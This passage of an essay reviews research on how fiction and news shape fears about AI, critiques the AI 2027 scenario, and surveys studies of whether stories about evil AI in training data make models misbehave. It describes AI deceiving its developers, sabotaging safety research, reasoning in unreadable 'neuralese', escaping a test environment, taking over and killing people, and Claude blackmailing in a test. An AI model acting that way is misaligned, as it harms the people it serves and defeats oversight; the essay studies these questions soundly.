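| Hope: computers do more of our daily tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Hope: better medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Fear: we rely on machines too much and they replace people | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
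| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Fear: we prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Fear: our bodies become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only two of the eight claims excited more people than they worried. The claim closest to a catastrophe story, about computers becoming more powerful than humans, worried slightly fewer people than the claims about losing jobs and human company. It is also much milder than any of the films because it doesn't mention anyone dying, so the 30% who thought it likely weren't necessarily expecting AI to attack humanity.

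The survey gives a few hints about where these ideas come from. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, which is the confusion the Royal Society had complained about. Only 14 mentioned fiction, of whom six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues thought this was too few to draw any conclusion from, and they were right, because people can pick up an idea from a film and forget its source.

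It is also hard to tell whether film-goers are more afraid of AI than other people, because few people have seen no films about it. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 American poll in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI. Researchers can still compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch a little, but the results don't always point towards fear. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support AI image generators. This correlation doesn't show whether the films made them like the technology or whether people who like technology watch more science fiction.

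### Experiments with fiction

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the story, so enthusiasts and sceptics should end up in both groups. Very few experiments on AI have used fiction this way. The experiment people are most likely to cite on killer robots didn't show anybody a story.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether science fiction explains why so many Americans oppose autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting films to scare the public. Both sides assumed that the films influence public opinion, Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. The researchers gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and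 series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

Neither change made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons against letting a machine decide to kill. Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's dislike of these weapons has more to do with the weapons themselves than with the campaigners' language.

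That seems right about the label, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the films. Its participants had chosen what to watch years earlier, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition is another correlation. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, and it seems to have affected the enthusiasts. But an effect found in one subgroup and not in the whole sample needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. And if *The Terminator* had already influenced everyone in 1984, a reminder thirty years later might well add nothing.

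In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed people an entire film. They randomly assigned 65 adults from introductory social science classes to watch one of two 2012 comedies. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief who befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the control film, is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Participants answered questions straight after the film and again two weeks later. The analysis covered 56 people, 29 of whom saw the robot film.

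Those who saw *Robot & Frank* came away with a clearer idea of what a humanoid robot is. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and people who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there after two weeks, which makes this one of the few studies to check whether an effect lasts. Only the first step comes from the random assignment, though. The later steps are correlations among the participants, and 56 people, most of them women of about 21, are a small group on which to base a claim about audiences. (The researchers explain that it is hard to recruit people for a session lasting about two hours, which is probably why so few experiments use whole films.)

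The study's main limitation here is that the robot is friendly. The results support the idea that a film can change how people think about a technology they have never encountered, but they can't show that a film about a murderous machine would frighten people. The two kinds of film might not have equal and opposite effects, because a viewer can easily imagine owning a domestic robot but may not expect to meet a Terminator.

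Wilder stories may influence audiences less. Appel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people read stories containing true and false information and then took a quiz about the real world. Participants used what they had read, including the false parts, but less so when the story's setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary. People may keep facts from an obviously invented world separate from the rest of what they know. If so, the features that make a film easy to ridicule, such as time travel and chrome skulls, may also make it less misleading.

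Fiction can also affect more than fear. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It found no evidence that the stories made people lose trust in politics, which is the usual worry. The stories were not specifically about AI, so applying the result to *The Terminator* would be a guess. But the result does show that an experiment measuring only fear could miss other effects.

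### Warnings that are not fiction

Researchers have done much more work on news articles, headlines and talks than on films. These warnings take minutes rather than hours, and they make claims about the real world, which gives audiences a reason to believe them that films don't. Their effects are therefore not evidence that films have the same effects.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. They collected 900 responses from Americans online and kept the 815 from people who passed a reading test. Most participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, either with phrases such as "how they think" or without them. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions about AI. This is some evidence against the view that anthropomorphism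 in the press misleads the public, although the study covered only a single session, and years of exposure might have an effect.

A separate group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in views with how well they fit no change. The factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for society and 37 for testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in a catastrophe story.

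The shift in views about society is the more convincing result, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about testing differed each time and came in a fixed order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the change. Both results compare the same people before and after reading, and those people could probably guess how a packet about doom was meant to affect them.

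The largest shift came from a live event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

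That figure makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

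The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of the roughly 180 who came are missing from the matched results. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, although the researchers, unlike the audience, weren't told to assume that AI companies would be unimpeded. And 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares mention most of these problems, as well as the social pressure to agree with a speaker one has just heard. The audience wasn't surveyed again a week later, so the results don't show whether any change in opinion lasted.

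The best evidence on ordinary readers comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, the rise was 0.25.

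Non-fiction warnings raise fear, usually by a modest amount, but nobody in these studies checked whether it lasted beyond the session. It is still unknown whether catastrophe films raise it too. The 2026 review *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* covers research published up to 2025 and concludes that the effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context. A decisive experiment would be difficult because most adults have already seen the films, so showing them again would measure only the effect of one more viewing. The claim that Hollywood has made the public afraid of AI currently rests on correlations and on the plausibility of the idea.

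### Whether fear crowds out other concerns

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. If it does, people who read the existential headlines should have cared less than the control group about bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, these readers instead rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third and largest experiment, the headlines had no clear effect on how capable AI seemed of causing these harms, how likely the harms seemed or how much people thought they would matter.

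Critics of extinction talk could cite the second experiment. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance, with an adjusted *p* of 0.051. The drop isn't trivial, since as a share of the scale it is about two-thirds as large as the rise in fear of catastrophe in the first experiment. But the same readers seemed to think immediate harms more likely, though that result was weaker, and the drop in impact did not reappear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi therefore fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

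People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Five alarming headlines did not change that order. Campaigners who want the public to worry more about AI have noticed the same thing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the paper recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The tests were meant to find effective campaign messages, so they aren't a neutral test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. But if extinction is too remote to hold people's attention, it seems unlikely to make them forget about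 their jobs.

However, a rating scale may be a poor way to detect distraction, since people can give every danger a ten, whereas legislatures and foundations have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the subject, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention unresolved. It also cites researchers who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make well-documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

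The argument about institutions has several steps, and people who make it often skip some. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, without either causing the other. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money made governments or companies neglect present harms. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from those harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

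Government actions in 2023 can support either side. President Biden's executive order followed months of public warnings about extinction, but it covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety tests. Days later, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. The summit's focus may have been a sensible division of labour or the distraction that critics describe. To find out, researchers would have to compare how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which came out only a few months earlier.

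## AI 2027 and other stories written as forecasts

Researchers who study audiences have mostly tested fiction and factual warnings separately, but one of the most widely read recent warnings about AI is both. In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and loses control of the AI it creates. In one of the two endings, AI exterminates humanity in 2030. They include dates, quantities and footnotes, and say their goal was "predictive accuracy".

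### How the authors worked

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a shorter scenario about the years up to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he correctly expected American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step in text. Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record, Larsen had founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts of the story.

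The first draft of AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped, and the story was written again the same way. AI 2027 draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis and decide what to do next.

The forecasting models influenced the plot less than a reader might guess. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that when the team started writing in 2024, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every mental task. By publication his median had slipped to 2028. The team kept the original dates because moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, and the timing models mainly explained their reasoning. They all still considered 2027 one of the most likely single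 years, which is compatible with a later median because a forecast can peak early and have a long tail of later dates.

A forecaster also can't build a good story by choosing the most likely event at every point. Lifland's example is a shock with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chose the likelier outcome would leave it out. But if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. AI 2027 therefore includes some events that its authors considered individually unlikely, and Lifland thinks it should have included more. This is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but the writer decides which unlikely events to include.

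### What each step rests on

AI 2027 starts with computing power, where it mostly extends existing trends. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the story, the data centres OpenBrain is building in late 2025 will let it train a model with 10²⁸, 500 times as many. AI 2027 calls its forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest.

In March 2027 OpenBrain gets a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. The main evidence for this date comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI. METR estimates how long programming tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version of the measure. This "time horizon" doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months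 after that.

The trend alone doesn't lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027. At one doubling every four months, fewer than six doublings fit into the 23 months after April 2025, and they multiply the time horizon by about 54. A superhuman coder would have to handle tasks that take a person years, so AI 2027 gives a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 15% less time than the one before (my figure, for illustration), 12 doublings would fit into the same period and multiply the time horizon by about 4,100.

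About twelve doublings then fit into the same 23 months, so the horizon grows more than 4,000-fold. The doubling times add up to 4 + 4(0.85) + 4(0.85)² + … = 4/(1 − 0.85), or about 27 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

Lifland argues that an AI that was better than people at long projects would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite and the curve has to rise steeply at some point. He also thinks that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. In the original model he gave this faster curve and the ordinary exponential 45% each, with 10% for something slower. He admits that the shape is very hard to set, and that his belief in the faster curve hardly depends on past data. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the horizon should become infinite in 2027 and not, say, 2053, and the answer is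 mostly judgement.

OpenBrain then goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need for each stage, then shortens that time to allow for help from AI. In March 2027, the company's AI workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but because of bottlenecks the pace of progress only quadruples. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Nobody has observed a feedback loop like this one, and AI 2027 says AI's improvement that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it describes.

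The AI's disloyalty comes from its training. OpenBrain rewards its model Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks and for being honest, but outside a narrow range of questions the company can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting success, knowledge and influence, and treats honesty the way a chief executive might treat an annoying regulation. This mechanism is believable because today's chatbots already flatter their users. The particular goals are a guess, though, and Lifland recalls giving them a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

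The politics show most clearly how the needs of the plot shape the scenario. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of an earlier model, Agent-2. As a result, China's leading company is only two months behind OpenBrain when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their research. With a two-year lead, OpenBrain could stop to investigate and still be well ahead, and the story would lose its central dilemma. Such a theft is plausible, but nobody could predict from trends that it would happen in February.

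A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins the government's trust, directs the building of robot factories and makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart. Once people get in the way of its factories, the merged AI kills them with biological weapons. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. So they thought this outcome was about as likely as not, even if everything before it in the story came true.

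In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and a small group of people stays in control. Its authors tried to write a version in which people had enough time to be confident of success, but they couldn't make the diplomacy realistic. They also wanted a second ending so that readers wouldn't overestimate how certain they were of disaster.

### A story by two critics of reasoning from stories

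In 2007 Yudkowsky published his essay against generalizing from fictional evidence. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose middle section tells a fictional story of catastrophe. A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which reasons in a form people can't read. Sable copies itself outside the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer. People give Sable more computers in the hope that it will find cures, until it no longer needs human help.

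Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to make their argument concrete, and they expect real events to go differently. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. An amateur playing a top chess program can expect to lose without foreseeing its moves.

This is consistent with the 2007 essay as long as the argument persuades readers and Sable's story doesn't, but the writers can't control that. The chess comparison also assumes some of what is in dispute. We know chess programs beat amateurs because we have seen them do it many times under fixed rules, and we have no such record for superintelligence.

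*AI 2027* makes the same comparison, likening guessing a smarter AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better player. Kokotajlo's team guessed anyway, because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they just wrote that the AI would find a way. An uneventful 2027 would count against their story but not against Sable's, which has no dates or probabilities.

### What the detail is good for

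A reader who disagrees with *AI 2027* can point to the step they think is wrong. In March 2027, for example, OpenBrain's models start doing some of their reasoning in long lists of numbers that they pass back to themselves, instead of in readable text. *AI 2027* calls this "neuralese". One token of text (a word or part of a word) carries about 17 bits of information, and the lists might carry over a thousand times more. *AI 2027* says that if AI still reasons in mostly faithful English at that stage, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more optimistic. A worried company or regulator can therefore watch for the use of neuralese.

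Writing AI 2027 in detail also taught its authors how hard it was to write a safe ending, which they hadn't realized until they tried. AI 2027 compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script.

CFG, a European think tank, contrasts Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which describes a single future, with scenarios from the energy company Shell and the United Nations climate panel, which set several futures side by side. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they split in October 2027, after most of the technical assumptions have already come true. Neither covers a future in which AI progress stalls, which many sceptics would consider the most likely.

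### Objections and replies

Detail makes a story easier to believe, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who read that the break would follow a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason, though a break with one specific cause can't be more likely than a break with any cause. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors hoped a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. That feeling, which Alexander's skill as a writer strengthens, helps a warning get attention, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

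*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a podcast page, puts the story's readership in the millions. Vice President Vance has read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and he said so to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. OpenBrain's committee faces the same problem in the story. Vance could easily have held that view without reading the story, so his answer doesn't show that it influenced him.

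The most detailed technical criticism came from the pseudonymous writer titotal, who attacked the timing model. One weakness is that the result of the sum above, 4/(1 − 0.85), doesn't depend on the time horizon that AI starts with, so the forecast needs a very good argument for its curve. A model that could manage only one-second tasks in April 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could manage a full day's work, if both had the same first doubling time.

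Forecasters within the project also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timing forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Lifland accepts some of titotal's technical points, and in July 2025 the team announced changes to the model that pushed its median back by a year and a half. The team also found that it had drawn one of its published curves incorrectly. Lifland rejects titotal's argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

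Others objected to the forecast as a whole. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said when the story came out that it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. In July 2026 the newsletter Faster, Please proposed that readers of the team's next scenario could treat all of it as absurd if one key premise is absurd. This rule is modelled on the treatment of lying witnesses, and it is too harsh in general because a forecaster who guesses badly isn't lying. But it works for a premise on which everything else depends. Most of *AI 2027* fails without the rapid takeoff, while replacing the biological weapons with something else wouldn't affect the argument much.

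AI 2027 anticipates the Hollywood objection. In its account of May 2027, most people still underestimate AI, partly "because it sounds like science fiction". That may well prove true, but it isn't evidence for the rest of the forecast.

### The record so far

Several of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to check. The results below come from the AI Futures Project's grading of its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

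| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Two months at most among the top American companies |
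| China starts merging its AI projects under state direction | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months by one index, probably more in reality |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Not true of OpenAI or Anthropic by August |

*AI 2027* did well on money and the gap with China. It overestimated AI scores on software tests, as did the respondents to a 2025 survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. They expected 88% on the same test by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. The worst errors in the table are about what governments and companies would do.

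The authors summarise the numerical predictions by estimating how fast reality is moving compared with the story. The $500 billion valuation, for example, came about six months after publication instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Overall, they estimate that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. The story reaches superintelligence 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 49 months (32/0.65), until mid-2029. The authors' adjusted estimate is mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

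In August they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. Other results depend on choices that are hard to check. METR's time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace when they compared them with a curve their model had actually produced, but at 66% when they used the faulty curve published in 2025. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming ranged from 1.04 times, in a METR study that probably understated the effect, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

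The authors consider their prediction about public concern their biggest error, because the survey they chose to measure it showed no increase. They suspect they chose the wrong survey, and the 110 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post a few weeks later suggest they may be right.

Some real events came sooner than in *AI 2027* or had no counterpart in it. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers and survive there if it escaped. A real OpenAI model left its test environment and reached Hugging Face in July 2026, though it didn't show that it could survive on its own. That same month, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat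 and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the request. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders still argue in October 2027 for going at almost full speed.

This record is useful evidence about the speed of AI progress but much weaker evidence about the catastrophe, because the graded predictions are mostly about revenue, computing power and test scores. A forecaster could get all of those right and still be wrong about whether an advanced AI would deceive its makers.

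### How a scenario differs from a film

*Terminator 2* dates Skynet's awakening to the minute, on a day in August 1997. That is more precise than anything in *AI 2027*, but James Cameron never claimed that it would happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland did make forecasts, and they have published revisions in both directions. After the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected.

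A forecaster who keeps revising a date can avoid ever being plainly wrong, so it matters that the earlier versions remain public. Unlike a film, AI 2027 also has an online model in which readers can change the assumptions and see how the date changes.

The team's next story, *AI 2040*, is harder to test against events. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments ignore the plan, that won't show whether it would have worked.

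Kokotajlo is still making testable predictions. In November 2026, when Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' views that superintelligence could arrive the next year, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. This disagreement will be easier to test than Hubinger's 10%. If no such explosion happens by then, someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely to be right should give Erdil's more than a 61% chance of being the better one.

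## Stories about evil AI as training data

In *AI 2027*, the disloyal model Agent-4 has the job of designing its successor. Researchers have since turned that passage into a test question. A language model imagines that it is designing its successor and chooses whether to give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model itself. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote their story for people, but it is on the internet, where companies collect training text for models. If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, such stories could make later models more likely to choose the disloyal answer.

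Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the hypothesis, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. But he thinks the mechanism is probably real and would matter a great deal if research confirmed it.

### How a story could change a model's behaviour

When a prompt describes a pretrained model as an AI, the model has to predict what an AI would do next using only what it learned from its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays a particular character.

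The situation matters as well as the character. To use invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that an AI character is a villain, and that a scene with a guilty secret and a shutdown deadline is 50 times as common in text about villainous AIs as in text about well-behaved ones. That scene raises the odds of a villain from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about one in three. In this way, a model could behave well in millions of ordinary conversations and badly in the few that resemble a thriller. Post-training makes the well-behaved character much more likely, but it may work less reliably in situations unlike its examples.

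Models can also act on a plain description of an AI. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained a model on text stating that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes it. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two facts and answered in German.

Anthropic reported a similar case in a commercial model. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own safety research, probably because transcripts of that research were public. The company had to train the behaviour out. This is the clearest case of a real model imitating a misaligned AI in its training text, though the text came from a safety experiment rather than fiction.

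Turner notes that much of the misbehaviour researchers have found in models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. To test the last explanation, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Models trained with and without text about AI

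Tice and colleagues did this with small models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They trained the models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, for roughly $35,000 each. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. For the others, the researchers added invented documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly.

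Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from blog posts, podcasts, textbooks and other writing about AI safety. In each question, an AI must choose between two actions. The misaligned action is tempting because it would help with many goals, for example by avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources.

The researchers generated about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents to match each of 2,671 questions. Some read like research papers or news articles, and others like science fiction or film plots. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions so they could check whether a model had learned more than the answers to the test.

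The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results after identical post-training, with a prompt that describes the models as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Matching documents | No matching documents | Matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
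| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth or so | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples added only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered and lasted through post-training. This is strong evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data can affect how the model behaves when it plays an AI.

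The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points, to 51%, which is about what a model would get by guessing. It made no difference on the questions without matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early on may be easier to train out of it later.

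Bad examples did much more damage when a model got them only during midtraining, a stage near the end when developers switch to higher-quality text, than when it got them throughout training. The model that got them throughout had the same examples in midtraining, plus about ten times as many earlier. This result doesn't fit the idea that more stories about evil AI simply produce more evil AI, and the researchers have no clear explanation for it. Science fiction appears throughout ordinary web text, so it probably resembles the examples spread across training more than those concentrated at the end.

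Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining text cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. The experiment can't show how much of this improvement, if any, came from removing stories, because the filter removed far more than fiction. It dropped any document that mentioned one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet. It also dropped any that named OpenAI, Anthropic or one of 29 AI safety organisations, used a general term such as "large language model", or contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". One document it removed was a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, which mentioned a robot that looks for land mines. In total, the filter removed over 9% of the text, and technical terms triggered it most often.

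Part of the improvement may come from a weaker tendency to choose answers by their position, rather than from anything the models learned about AI. The model trained on ordinary text had this tendency most strongly. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, however well or badly it would otherwise behave. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance.

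Tice and colleagues separately tested two sets of fiction with benevolent characters. One set was public-domain novels with a good AI written in, including a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about specific dangerous choices, which the researchers count as a negative result. They think the novels may spend too many words on scenery and plot, or that the model may be too small to work out from Huck's companion what to do about its own shutdown. The successful documents also resembled the test much more closely than the fiction did.

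When the researchers then trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all the models began to misbehave more generally, including the one trained on good examples. The benefit of those examples did survive harmless further training on programming and multiple-choice questions.

A smaller experiment suggests that such benefits can fade quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated samples. Their model was trained on about five million tokens of such documents, while Tice's models were trained on at least 500 million, which may explain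 the different results.

### Why Claude blackmailed Kyle

The models that Tice and colleagues trained were too small to run an office email account, so they couldn't take Anthropic's blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues worked with Claude itself and considered three explanations for its behaviour in the test: its safety training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, training in other skills had spilled over, or the safety training had left a gap.

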